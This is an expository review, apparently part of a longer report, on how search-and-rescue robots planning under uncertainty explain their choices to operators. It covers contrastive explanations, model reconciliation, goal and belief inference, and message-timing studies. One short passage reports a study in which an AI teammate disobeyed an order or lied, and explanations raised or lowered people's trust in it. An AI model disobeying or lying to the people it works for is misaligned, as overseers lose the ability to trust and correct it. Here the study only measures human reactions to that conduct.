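The map also can't show how useful a new reading would be. Two squares might both be at 49%, one on the participant's route and the other six squares out of the way. If a second scan of the nearby square comes back negative, the participant saves the one turn it takes to open the box. A negative scan of the distant square saves 13 turns: six out, six back and one to open the box. A negative reading has a 46% chance, so scanning the nearby square saves about half a turn on average and scanning the distant one saves about six. The heatmap gives both squares the same colour and the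 drone's formula gives them the same reward for uncertainty, but uncertainty is only a rough guide to how useful a scan would be.

Finally, the map doesn't show what the robot would do after each possible reading. A second, dashed arrow pointing west, labelled "if the next scan of the east square is negative", would have better prepared the participant between the two squares. To draw it, the planner would have to work out in advance what the robot would do after either result. Tabrez and colleagues didn't test such a display, and with more than one or two branches it would soon become unreadable.

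## How can a robot answer an operator who would have chosen differently?

An operator who questions a robot's choice often has another one in mind. "Why did the drone fly right?" may mean "Why didn't it fly up?" A *contrastive explanation* compares the two options. Kraske and colleagues developed a way to do this for a search drone that plans with a POMDP. The operator draws the path they would have taken, and a program calculates what that path and the drone's policy would each achieve on average.

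### Comparing two options goal by goal

The program could simply report two average rewards. That would show that the drone's policy is better, but not what makes it better. Kraske and colleagues therefore split the reward into *features*, which here are mostly goals, such as finding the target or visiting a place the operator has marked. For each one, the program calculates a *feature expectation*:

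$$\mu^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \phi(b_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi, b_0\right]$$

The function φ has one entry for each goal, which gives the probability that the drone achieves that goal at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. The result is the amount of each goal that the policy π achieves on average from the starting belief *b₀*, with later achievements counting for less. If γ is 0.95, a place the drone is certain to reach after four moves scores 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The value of the policy is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight of its goal.

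In the first case study, a simulated drone searches a grid for a target that is equally likely to be in any cell. The drone gets a noisy reading if the target is within one cell of it and an exact reading if the target is in the same cell. Finding the target is worth 500 points, and visiting a marked cell in the top left corner is worth 3. The mission ends when the drone finds the target or has just enough battery left to fly home.

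The drone takes a roundabout route and finds the target in the top right corner. An operator who now knows where the target was might ask why the drone didn't fly up to the marked cell and then straight across.

| | Score for the target (weight 500) | Score for the marked cell (weight 3) | Average value | Points in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 | 366 | 270 |
| Operator's path | 0.296 | 0.684 | 150 | 334 |

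The operator's path would have earned more in this run, even though its average value is less than half that of the drone's policy.

The published figures fit a five-by-five grid, a start in the bottom left corner and a discount factor of 0.95. Under these assumptions, the operator's path reaches the target in eight moves and earns 500 × 0.95⁸ + 3 × 0.95⁴ = 334 points. The drone took 12 moves and missed the marked cell, so it earned 500 × 0.95¹² = 270. But the operator's path crosses only nine of the 25 cells. If the target had been in any of the other 16, that path would have earned only about 2 points, for the marked cell. The drone's choice therefore looks bad only to someone who already knows where the target was.

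The scores also show how much the operator's goals would have to differ from the drone's to justify the operator's path. That path scores higher than the drone's policy only if the marked cell is worth more than about 336 points, instead of 3.

### Is it fair to compare a policy with a fixed path?

The drone's policy can change course after every reading, while the operator's path is an open-loop plan. The path is also very short, which matters more. Suppose the drone followed it to the top right corner and then swept back and forth through the rest of the grid, ignoring the noisy readings and stopping early only if it found the target. It could visit 24 of the 25 cells and return home in 24 moves, within the battery limit. This longer path scores 0.566 on the target and earns 285 points on average, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap between 150 and 366.

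Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the operator that the drone's policy finds the target about twice as often. That is a reasonable summary for the short path, but an operator who draws that path probably doesn't mean that the drone should give up at the corner. It would be more useful to compare the policy with the longer path. The longer path would find the target 96% of the time, so no policy could find it much more often, and the main advantage of the drone's policy would be speed.

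Kraske and colleagues accept part of this criticism, calling it a substantial assumption that the operator would stick to one path whatever the drone sensed. Ideally, they write, the operator's alternative could also react to new information without requiring much more input. Their formula already works for such an alternative, but it is hard to draw one on a map. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain reinforcement-learning agents, lets people describe an alternative in words, such as more conservative behavior. A similar tool for search might turn "go row by row, but check any signal" into a policy that the program could compare with the drone's.

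### What would an operator make of the scores?

Discounting makes the scores lower than the real frequencies, although Kraske and colleagues describe them as frequencies. A drone on the operator's path would reach the marked cell 84% of the time, because in the other 16% it would find the target first. The discount then lowers 0.84 to 0.684. Kraske and colleagues attribute scores below 1 to missions that end early, which explains only the drop from 1 to 0.84. The target score of 0.296 likewise corresponds to a 36% chance of finding the target. Reporting the undiscounted chance and the average search time separately would be clearer.

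Kraske and colleagues wrote the example explanations by hand and left generating them automatically to future work. Their second case study shows why the wording is difficult. The operator asks why the drone didn't visit a marked cell in the far corner. The battery allows only 12 moves, too few to get there and back, so the program shortens the operator's path. The drone's policy scores 0.550 on the target and the shortened path scores 0.241. Both score zero on the far cell.

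Those zeros show that neither option reaches the cell, but they don't show that reaching it is impossible. The suggested explanation is that the battery makes it impossible, which Kraske and colleagues knew from how they had set up the problem. The battery has its own score, for how often the drone runs into the limit, but that score has a weight of zero. A program that used only scores and weights would calculate that the battery made no difference.

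There were no users in either case study, so we don't know whether these explanations would help an operator.

The comparison also assumes that the drone's belief is right. Suppose a witness has told the operator that the target is in the top right corner. If the operator gives that corner a probability above about 0.78 and spreads the rest evenly over the other cells, the operator's path is better than the drone's policy. (This assumes the drone's 270 points are typical for a target in that corner.) The program would still report 366 against 150. The formula accepts any starting belief, so the program could repeat the calculation with the operator's, but it would first need a way to obtain that belief.

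### Correcting the operator's model

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting such mismatches. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it in terms of cost. A robot's plan is puzzling if the operator's model contains a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the operator's model into a new model $\hat{M}$, in which the robot's plan $\pi_R$ costs no more than any other:

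$$C_{\hat{M}}(\pi_R) = \min_{\pi}\, C_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a robot takes ten minutes to cross a building through the basement. The operator's floor plan shows a five-minute corridor and a locked basement door. In fact, the corridor has collapsed, the basement door is open, and rubble blocks a staircase in another wing. The robot could choose between three explanations:

- A full update reports all three changes, including the staircase, which has nothing to do with the route.
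- A plan-only update reports that the basement door is open. This shows that the route works, but the corridor still looks faster.
- A minimal complete update reports the door and the corridor, which is just enough to show that the route is the best one.

A minimal update saves radio time, but Chakraborti and colleagues point out that when a robot explains several plans in turn, a new correction can make an earlier plan look like a bad choice again.

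### How did people use these explanations?

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies with maps of a mock disaster site. In the first, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve of them could mark as many changes on the map as they liked, and they usually marked every change. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete updates. Since the task was to mark changes on a map, the results don't show that people would naturally explain a plan that way. Many participants also added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives.

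In the second study, 27 people played an outside commander. Each saw 12 maps, which they knew might differ from the robot's, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. They believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible.

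Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer, but they show the accuracy only in a chart. The study had no comparison group without access to explanations. After a full or minimal complete update, the right answer was always that the plan was the best possible, so a participant who noticed this pattern could answer without reading the update. The plan-only updates are a better test because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), they showed only that the plan was workable. Participants generally recognised this too.

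People did not always ask for explanations when the theory predicted, and sometimes asked when it predicted they wouldn't. They did not ask in about 40% of the cases where the plan looked worse than necessary on their own map, and they did ask in about a third of the cases where it looked like the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that some participants failed to notice better routes and that the scoring encouraged caution.

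The scoring could have encouraged participants to ask for explanations. If an explanation always settles the question, asking guarantees 45 points, while guessing with a probability *p* of being right earns 70*p* − 20 on average. Asking therefore scores higher on average unless *p* is above 0.93. Participants also knew that their map might be wrong, so a plan that looked best on it could still be a poor one. Model reconciliation assumes a plan needs no explanation if it matches what the operator expects, but an operator who doubts their own map may reasonably still want an explanation.

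In a 2018 technical report on the same studies, Chakraborti and colleagues also compare explaining the robot's best plan with doing what the commander expects. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Plans that looked best on the commander's outdated map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. The two cost averages may come from different maps, so the true difference could be smaller. The researchers also count 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining, although 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324, so all the report's figures need some caution.

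For a search robot, the bigger limitation is that the robot's map always showed correctly where the rubble was. With such a map, a single fact can rule out the operator's alternative. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) bases a dialogue on this. The person proposes a plan, the program refutes it with a fact such as a blocked location, and they repeat this until the person has no plan left to propose. In the grid search, no fact rules out the operator's path, because it could find the target and, in the run shown, would have found it sooner.

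The robot in the rescue study also knew exactly what was on the commander's map. That is plausible if both start from the same floor plan, but less plausible after an hour of radio messages. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, describes a robot that keeps one graph of its own knowledge and plan and another of the knowledge and plan it infers the person has, so that it can compare them. If the inference is wrong, the robot might correct a mistake that the operator hasn't made.

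### Working out the operator's goals from one choice

Sometimes the operator accepts the robot's information but cares more about something else. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, try to identify this kind of disagreement from a single action that the operator would have preferred. The program looks for new goal weights $\hat{w}$ that make the operator's action at least as good as the robot's, while staying as close as possible to the robot's weights *w*:

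$$\min_{\hat{w} \ge 0} \lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^{\hat{w}}(b, a_{\text{operator}}) \ge Q^{\hat{w}}(b, a_{\text{robot}})$$

The double bars add up the sizes of the changes to the weights. The program estimates the *Q* values with an online planner.

In an example about building repairs rather than rescue, a planner assigns two repairpeople to three buildings based on noisy reports of heating and cooling faults. The penalty for a fault that lasts too long is 250 points in building 1 and 125 in each of the others. At one point all three buildings have faults, and the planner sends both people to building 1. A user might prefer to send one of them to building 2.

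All the weights start at 1. The program finds that the user's choice makes sense if the weight for building 1 drops to 0.68, which lowers the penalty there from 250 points to 170, and the other weights stay almost the same. The planner could then tell the user that they seem to give building 1 only about 70% of the weight the planner uses, and remind them that a fault there carries a higher penalty. If the user really disagrees about the penalty, the planner could adopt the user's weights, although this paper doesn't go that far.

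### Why isn't one choice enough?

The search in the two-room building shows the difficulty with simpler numbers. With a belief of 0.6 for room 1 and 0.4 for room 2, and a weight of 1 for both goals, the robot starts with room 1, but the operator would have started with room 2. If we ignore the value of later searches, the operator's choice makes sense whenever

$$0.4\,w_2 \ge 0.6\,w_1$$

The smallest change that satisfies this is to lower the weight of room 1 to 0.67. Raising the weight of room 2 to 1.5 would also work, but the program would reject that larger change. The operator may actually think room 2 is three times as important as room 1. One choice rules out some weights but leaves infinitely many possible, and the program reports those closest to the robot's own.

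Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many different weights can lead to the same action, and that their estimate is sometimes poor, especially when the user's weights are far from the planner's. They hope several rounds of explanation and feedback will improve it, but they have not yet tested the method with users.

More rounds won't help if the operator disagrees with the robot's belief rather than its goals. The program evaluates both actions with the robot's belief, so it can explain the operator's choice only by a difference in goals. Suppose the operator has heard the shout from the earlier example, which raises the probability for room 2 to 0.727. Room 2 is then the sensible place to start even if both rooms matter equally. The program would still tell the operator that they seem to care less about room 1, which is false and could easily offend them.

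Watching more of the operator's choices might not reveal the mistake either. Suppose the only aim is to find the victim quickly, but the value of finding someone may differ between rooms. A policy's value then depends on each room's probability multiplied by the value of finding someone there. Hearing the shout multiplies an operator's odds for room 2 by four. An operator who hasn't heard it but values a rescue from room 2 four times as much gets the same ratio between the rooms' products. If the two operators agree on how reliable the sensors are, they will make the same choices throughout the search, including whether to stop and listen.

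The difference still matters because a commander deciding whether to send a team into room 2 needs to know whether the chance of finding someone there is 0.4 or 0.727.

People consider both preferences and beliefs when they explain someone else's choice. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained why an agent went where it did. Some wrote that the agent preferred one place to another, and others that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open.

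### Treating the disagreement as one about beliefs

*Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) starts from the opposite assumption and treats a person's suggestion as an observation in the robot's POMDP. If the robot assumes that operators suggest the right room 80% of the time, the suggestion "try room 2" raises its belief in room 2 from 0.4 to 0.727. This would be appropriate for the operator who heard the shout. But if the operator had no new information and suggested room 2 because they were worried about water rising there, the robot would end up with a false belief.

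Stein (2021), in *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments*, uses the robot's beliefs to explain its own choice. The robot has to reach a goal that it can't yet see, and a neural network estimates from camera images how likely each route is to lead there. The explanation describes how those estimates would have to change for the robot to choose differently. In one example, it shows that the robot overestimated the probability that a classroom led to the goal. People would expect the classroom to be a dead end and take the hallway. An engineer can then correct the estimate. Stein tested the method in simulation.

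The robot that stops in the corridor to listen could give the same kind of answer. With the 80% microphone, listening first takes 13 minutes on average, and going straight to room 2 takes an average of 20 − 10*p* minutes, where *p* is the probability that the victim is there. Going straight to room 2 is therefore faster when *p* is above 0.7. The robot could say, "I would go straight to room 2 if I thought there was more than a 70% chance that she was there." An operator who has heard the shout and puts the chance at 72.7% can then tell that the robot is missing information, while one who only cares more about room 2 can see that the robot's reason is about probabilities. This wording would be easy to test with operators.

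### Can one method handle both?

Model reconciliation is defined to cover both beliefs and goals, because the model contains both, but each method tends to deal with only one of them. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers found in a brief search describes a tested method that corrects both for a robot that plans with probabilities.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, come closest. They don't assume that either the person or the robot starts with the right model, and either model may be missing knowledge, preferences or both. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. A language model then identifies which side lacks which fact, the robot states the update, and the person repeats it back.

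However, the models are lists of facts without probabilities. The reconciliation is complete when each side can predict what the other will do, but the robot could predict the operator's actions correctly while misunderstanding the reason for them. If it assumed that the operator valued room 2 four times as much, it would correctly predict every move of an operator who had heard the shout, but would never learn about the shout. Moorman and colleagues only proposed an experiment, in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party.

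*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When a user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model checks the robot's stored facts and gives the reason, for example that the microwave is recorded as closed. If the user replies that it's open, the program changes the stored fact.

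On 40 test situations, run three times each, the system was always right when it explained that it couldn't locate an object, and right 79% of the time when it explained an unmet condition, such as a closed door. Some of these errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a list of translations raised the figure to 92%. The figures average the judgements of one researcher and the language model that ran the system, although the two agreed closely. Besch and colleagues leave conflicting goals and a user study to future work.

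This way of correcting the robot would need to change for a search. The user can see the microwave, so the robot can reasonably accept what the user says about it. A commander who reports a shout doesn't know where the victim is, and a robot that recorded "victim in room 2" would stop searching everywhere else.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) assigns probabilities to what the person believes but treats the robot's own model as certain. Its method takes into account whether the person will accept the explanation. In one abstract example, two facts would make the person certain of the robot's conclusion, but the person gives those facts only a 9% chance of being true because they conflict with a rule the person believes. The robot therefore also has to tell the person that the rule is wrong, which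 raises the probability to 50%. The algorithms were tested on benchmark problems. To use this approach in a search, the robot would need probabilities for both what the operator believes and where the victim is.

A simpler option is for the robot to ask, when the operator picks room 2, "Do you have new information about room 2, or is it more urgent to search there?" If the operator has new information, the robot can update its belief according to how reliable the source is. If room 2 is more urgent, the robot can change the goal weights without changing its belief. An operator who has both reasons would need to give them separately.

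## How should a robot choose what to say, and when?

Even a well-worded explanation takes up the operator's time. An operator who is on the radio while three drones search can't read a comparison of options every time a drone turns. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires that operators understand why a robot recommends an action and that the explanation not significantly disrupt their task.

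Several research groups treat choosing what to say, and when, as a decision problem for the robot. The robot estimates what the operator believes, works out what each possible message would change, and speaks only if the value of the best message outweighs the disruption of interrupting. The methods differ mainly in how they define that value.

### Scoring a message by what the operator learns

Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, imagine an operator who manages several rescue robots and wants to hear about victims, but not about every pile of rubble. In their model, the operator has a belief too, and attaches a weight to each possibility according to how much it matters. They measure the operator's uncertainty by *weighted entropy*:

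$$S_w(p) = -\sum_i w_i\, p_i \ln p_i$$

This number is zero when the operator is certain and high when the operator is unsure about things with large weights. The value of a message is how much it lowers this number.

Suppose a room contains exactly one of four things: a victim (weight 10), a gas leak (5), rubble (1) or nothing (1). The operator thinks all four are equally likely, so the weighted entropy is 5.89. The robot has looked inside and is sure of what it reports.

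| Message | Weighted entropy afterwards | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a victim" | 0 | 5.89 |
| "There is no victim" | 2.56 | 3.33 |
| "There is no gas leak" | 4.39 | 1.50 |
| "There is no rubble" | 5.86 | 0.03 |
| "There is only rubble" | 0 | 5.89 |

The weights come from an example by Chitnis and colleagues that uses four unnamed types of object. In their simulations, the robot loses 10 points for sending a message worth less than 1, a penalty that represents the burden of interrupting. The robot therefore does not report the absence of rubble.

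In the last row, "There is only rubble" scores as high as "There is a victim" because it also settles whether a victim is there. The score measures how much the operator learns but not how urgent the news is, so it doesn't quite provide the victim alert that the researchers originally had in mind.

The operator can also choose whether the robot should report in pieces or wait and send one message. Sending "There is no victim" and then "There is only rubble" is worth 3.33 + 2.56 = 5.89, the same as sending only the second message. If the robot's reward is the square of each message's value, one message gives 34.7 and two give 17.6, so the robot does better by waiting. If the reward is the logarithm, one message gives 1.77 and two give 2.14, so it does better by reporting in pieces. On a simulated six-by-six grid with five objects to recover, the robot sent a message on 19% of steps with squares,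 24% with the plain values and 30% with logarithms. Planning took about 24 seconds, and the time grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

The robot can also learn the weights by sending messages and receiving a score for each. Nearly all of these messages are random at first, but only about 1% are after 20 missions. A program acted as the operator in these tests. A human operator would have to rate many useless messages, so the learning would have to happen in training exercises.

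Chitnis and colleagues put the robot's own task strictly first, so the robot never changes its route to get better information for the operator. That makes sense in their model, where the operator can't affect the environment. In a rescue, the operator can send a team, so a ten-second detour for a clearer picture could be more useful than keeping the drone on its route.

### A large change in belief may matter less than a small one

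The two-room building example shows what this kind of score leaves out. The operator and the robot both give room 1 a probability of 0.6, and the operator is about to send a human team, which needs ten minutes per room. Then the robot's microphone, which is 80% accurate, indicates one of the rooms.

| Microphone indicates | New probability of room 1 | Fall in entropy (both weights 1) | Average time saved by telling the operator |
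|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.857 | 0.26 | 0 minutes |
| Room 2 | 0.273 | 0.09 | 4.5 minutes |

Measured by entropy, the first message is three times as valuable as the second. But the operator would have sent the team to room 1 anyway, so only the second message changes the operator's decision.

The problem gets worse when the operator is confident and wrong. Suppose the operator gives room 1 a probability of 0.95, but the robot has good evidence for giving room 2 a probability of 0.95. The robot's message would swap the operator's probabilities for the two rooms without changing the entropy, so the message has a value of zero and the robot stays silent while the team enters the wrong room. This is nearly impossible in the simulations, where the human starts without a preference and learns only from the robot.

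Valuing messages by the minutes they save would avoid both problems, but the robot would have to know which decision the operator is about to make. It could perhaps learn this from the interface when the operator assigns a team.

### A patrol robot that tracks what the operator knows

Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, reward the robot for agreement instead. Their simulated robot patrols a corridor with an alarm in the middle that can be red or green. The operator can't see the alarm and depends on the robot's reports.

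The planner is a POMDP with an extra part in its state: the colour that the operator believes the alarm to be. At each step, the robot chooses a movement or a look at the alarm, and it sends a message or stays silent. It also decides whether to bet that both it and the operator have the right colour. A correct bet earns $r_{\text{sync}}$ and a wrong one costs $r_{\text{notSync}}$. The designers fix the ratio between them with a threshold β, which expresses how sure the robot should be before it bets:

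$$r_{\text{sync}} = \frac{1-\beta^2}{\beta^2}\; r_{\text{notSync}}$$

With β = 0.8, a correct bet earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 17.8. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the alarm is red, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the operator believes so. The probability that the alarm is red and the operator believes it is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so betting would lose 9.9 points on average. If the robot first sends a message that is certain to arrive, the probability rises to 0.95 and the bet earns 8.6 points on average. Sending the message loses only 1 point, so it is well worth doing. Once the operator knows the colour, repeating it earns nothing, so the robot stays quiet until the alarm changes.

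The threshold has to be chosen carefully. At 0.6, the robot could report "red" once without ever looking at the alarm, because the simulated alarm is red about 89% of the time in the long run. At 0.9, the robot could never be sure enough about one of the two colours. Renoux and colleagues tried several values and got sensible behaviour with 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green.

They also simulated lost messages, which are common in collapsed buildings and mountains. Losing 1% of messages made no significant difference, and losing 10% still gave good results on average, with more variation. At 30%, the robot stopped reporting green altogether, partly because of a flaw in the model. After one message, the robot estimates a 0.7 chance that the operator has the right colour. After a second identical message, the estimate is still 0.7, although the chance that at least one of two independent attempts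 gets through is 0.91. A rescue robot should be able to repeat itself or ask the operator to confirm.

Renoux and colleagues represent everything the operator learns from other sources with a single number, the probability that the operator's belief stays the same while the robot is silent. When they set it to 0.7, the robot sent more messages, and they had to raise the penalty for each message from 1 to 3 to reduce them. The robot can't learn from such a number that the operator has just heard a shout over the radio, and it can't take in messages from the operator either.

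Newer work tries to estimate the person's belief from observation. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this for a teammate who moves around a household with the robot, both in simulation and on a real robot. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) chooses messages that bring the robot's estimate of the user's model closer to its own plan and beliefs, an approach similar to model reconciliation. Both ideas suit a responder who works beside the robot. The robot has much less evidence about what an operator believes when that operator is two kilometres away and listening to three radio channels.

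### When should a robot justify its advice?

The reversing arrows in the mine game annoyed participants, and some asked for notice of such changes. The same group addressed this problem in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023). They use the word *justification* for an explanation that the robot offers when its advice departs from what the person expects. They measure the departure in two ways. *D* is the difference between the reward the system expects from its new advice and the reward the person expects from their own plan. *T* is the difference between the two paths, measured by counting the squares that lie on only one of them and giving nearby squares more weight.

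If the weight halves with every square of distance, two paths that split at once and differ for three squares each score 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1.75. If they split only after three shared squares, they score 0.22. The value of a justification is then

$$V = \max(\alpha D,\; \beta T,\; \gamma D + \kappa T)$$

and the robot speaks when *V* exceeds a cost that stands for workload and for the way people stop listening to frequent messages. The designers tune the cost and the four Greek letters by hand for each task.

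The system can't observe what the person expects, so it assumes that they expect whatever it last recommended. This assumption is convenient but unreliable, since people in the later experiment ignored about three in ten recommendations when they received no justification. It could still help a robot interrupt less often. For example, if a drone flying to a ridge has told the operator that it will go on to the hut unless it sees a torch, the operator will expect its turn towards the hut, and the drone doesn't need to justify it.

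Luebbers and colleagues tested the timing by showing ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction videos of a treasure hunt with drones. The videos paused whenever a justification was possible, and the students rated how useful one would be at that point.

| Timing | Justifications in 21 turns | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
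| When the value exceeded the cost | 5 | 4.16 |

The fixed interval is the fair comparison for the trigger because both gave five justifications, and the trigger clearly picked better moments. The low score for "every turn" is less informative. If five of those 21 moments had also averaged 4.16, the other 16 would have averaged about 1.8, so a player who received every justification would still have received the useful ones. The main objection to constant justification is that people tire of it and stop reading, which a study of ten people watching short videos couldn't show.

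### Consequences or probabilities?

The larger experiment tested what the drones should say, using the trigger to determine when they said it. Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 91 of them. Participants dug for 25 hidden treasures in a maze while drones scanned it and recommended paths. Some got justifications about consequences, such as how many moves the new and old paths were each expected to take on average to reach a treasure. Others saw how the probabilities on the map had changed. A third group got recommendations only.

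| | Consequences | Probabilities | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, on turns when the trigger fired | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Time per move on those turns | 1.7 s | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who heard about consequences found significantly more treasures than either of the other groups, and followed the advice more often. People who saw probabilities trusted the drones more than those who heard about consequences, but they took longer and did not find significantly more treasures than people who got no justifications. So the justifications that led people to trust the drones more helped them less, at least when the drones gave good advice. If the advice had been bad, being more willing to follow it would have hurt people's results.

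The third row is surprising because consequences raised compliance over silence by only seven points on the turns when the trigger fired, a difference that wasn't significant, compared with 13 points over the whole game. The justifications therefore seem to have worked less by persuading people on those turns than by making them more willing to follow the drones in general.

A notice of change may also need some context. In an online study with videos of inspection robots, *explanation styles for trustworthy autonomous systems* (2023) found that describing the robot's past actions helped people keep an accurate picture of its behaviour only if the explanation also included context. Some explanations without context made people confident without good reason.

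### Working out who is listening

A new volunteer and a drone pilot need different explanations. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a robot that infers the listener's type while it explains. The method also uses a POMDP, but the hidden part of the state is the listener's type. The robot's own task, evacuating a victim past fires, fences and puddles, has no hidden state.

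The system models five types of supervisor, each with different mistaken beliefs about the task. One type thinks that refuelling is pointless and that puddles can break the robot. The robot shows its actions one by one, and the supervisor marks each as expected or unexpected. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the supervisor's type, taking into account the explanations it has already given.

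The planner can hold back an explanation to see who is puzzled. If a supervisor marks the refuelling as unexpected, the robot learns their type and can explain the puddle before reaching it. The penalty for an explanation sequence is the sum of its messages and the steps that remain puzzling, with a weight that sets how much the messages count.

Forty people took part, half with personalised explanations and half with explanations meant to satisfy every type at once.

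| | For everyone | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time to go through the plan | 120 s | 101 s |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score (out of 4) | 2.60 | 3.45 |

All three differences were significant, which is good evidence that irrelevant corrections get in the way of relevant ones. But the researchers had taught each participant the mistakes of one type, so everybody fitted one of the five types exactly. The participants also marked every step, which no operator would do during a search. A rescue robot would have to infer the type from less information, such as which messages the operator opens.

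In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues propose that the robot infer two other hidden things, the person's trust in it and their ability to manage without it. The robot would observe whether people accept its suggestions and what happens as a result, and would weigh the progress its help brings against the mental effort of evaluating that help. The researchers have not yet tested this policy. In preliminary data from 36 people playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, explanations that named the most important feature led strong players to accept fewer bad suggestions and reject fewer good ones. The same explanations led weak players to reject fewer good suggestions, but not to accept fewer bad ones.

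### Does a better-suited style save more people?

The most direct test in a rescue setting is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022). In it, 46 students and recent graduates led a simulated team under time pressure. A search robot searched a flat map of a disaster site for 21 survivors and gave advice or asked for it. A second robot then carried out the leader's rescue plan.

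Kap wanted rescuers to rank five styles of explanation and wrote to all 36 teams of Lowland Rescue, a British volunteer organisation. Nobody had answered after three weeks, so Kap also invited non-experts and ended up with 21 participants. For the team leader's role, their first choice in every situation was an explanation that named the most important feature, such as a blocked entrance. Always using the top-ranked style would have left nothing to adapt, so Kap had the robot alternate between the top two styles for each kind of message and compared it with one that picked among styles at random.

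| | Random styles | "Adapted" styles |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 |
| Situation awareness score | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% |

Only the first three differences are significant. With 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't rule out an effect of style on the rescue. The robot never responded to the individual leader, so the study also didn't test adaptation in the ordinary sense. It does show that people rate a robot more highly when it uses popular styles. The group that trusted the robot more followed its advice less often, 4.7 times on average against 6.2. However, the published medians show the opposite, so there may be an error in the figures.

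*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made people feel better about the collaboration but didn't improve their performance.

### On request, at every decision, or after a surprise?

Explaining every decision has the best record under time pressure. In Wang, Pynadath and Hill's study, people working with a faulty robot under a time limit made better decisions when it stated its confidence. But they had only one robot and one decision per building. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, people watching several drones at once rarely checked the video behind every report.

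Explaining on request adds no work when the operator is satisfied, but it relies on the operator to notice when something is wrong. In the study by Chakraborti and colleagues, the outside commanders often didn't ask for an explanation, even when the plan looked worse than necessary on their own map.

People say they want a robot to explain itself after a surprise. In a study of a kitchen robot, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* found a preference for short explanations in surprising situations, giving the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it. The treasure hunt also supports explaining after a surprise, but it limited the number of turns rather than the time, so players could study a justification for as long as they liked. None of these studies compared all three rules with people running a search under time pressure.

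The closest recent result is about alerts rather than explanations. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned when to call its supervisor during exploration, using predictions of how well it would manage alone and how much a person could help. In a small study with a physical robot and mostly novice participants, exploration improved and the supervisor's workload fell. But participants trusted alerts from a fixed threshold slightly more, probably because these came at recognisable moments, such as when the robot stopped. A rescue team might reasonably accept a cruder trigger if everyone knows what sets it off.

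Some surprises call for an explanation more than others. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, gave 156 people online scenarios about a teammate's behaviour. Explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but lowered trust in one that had lied. A drone that leaves its assigned sector to follow a signal is like the teammate that disobeyed, so it should probably explain why before anyone asks.

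The rules can also be combined. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes short spoken alerts during rescue triage, with optional detail once the situation calms down, which fits what is known about workload. It also proposes giving more detail to people whose trust is high. That seems backwards for a search, because an operator who has begun to doubt the drone needs the detail most.

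## Can operators rely on what the explanation says?

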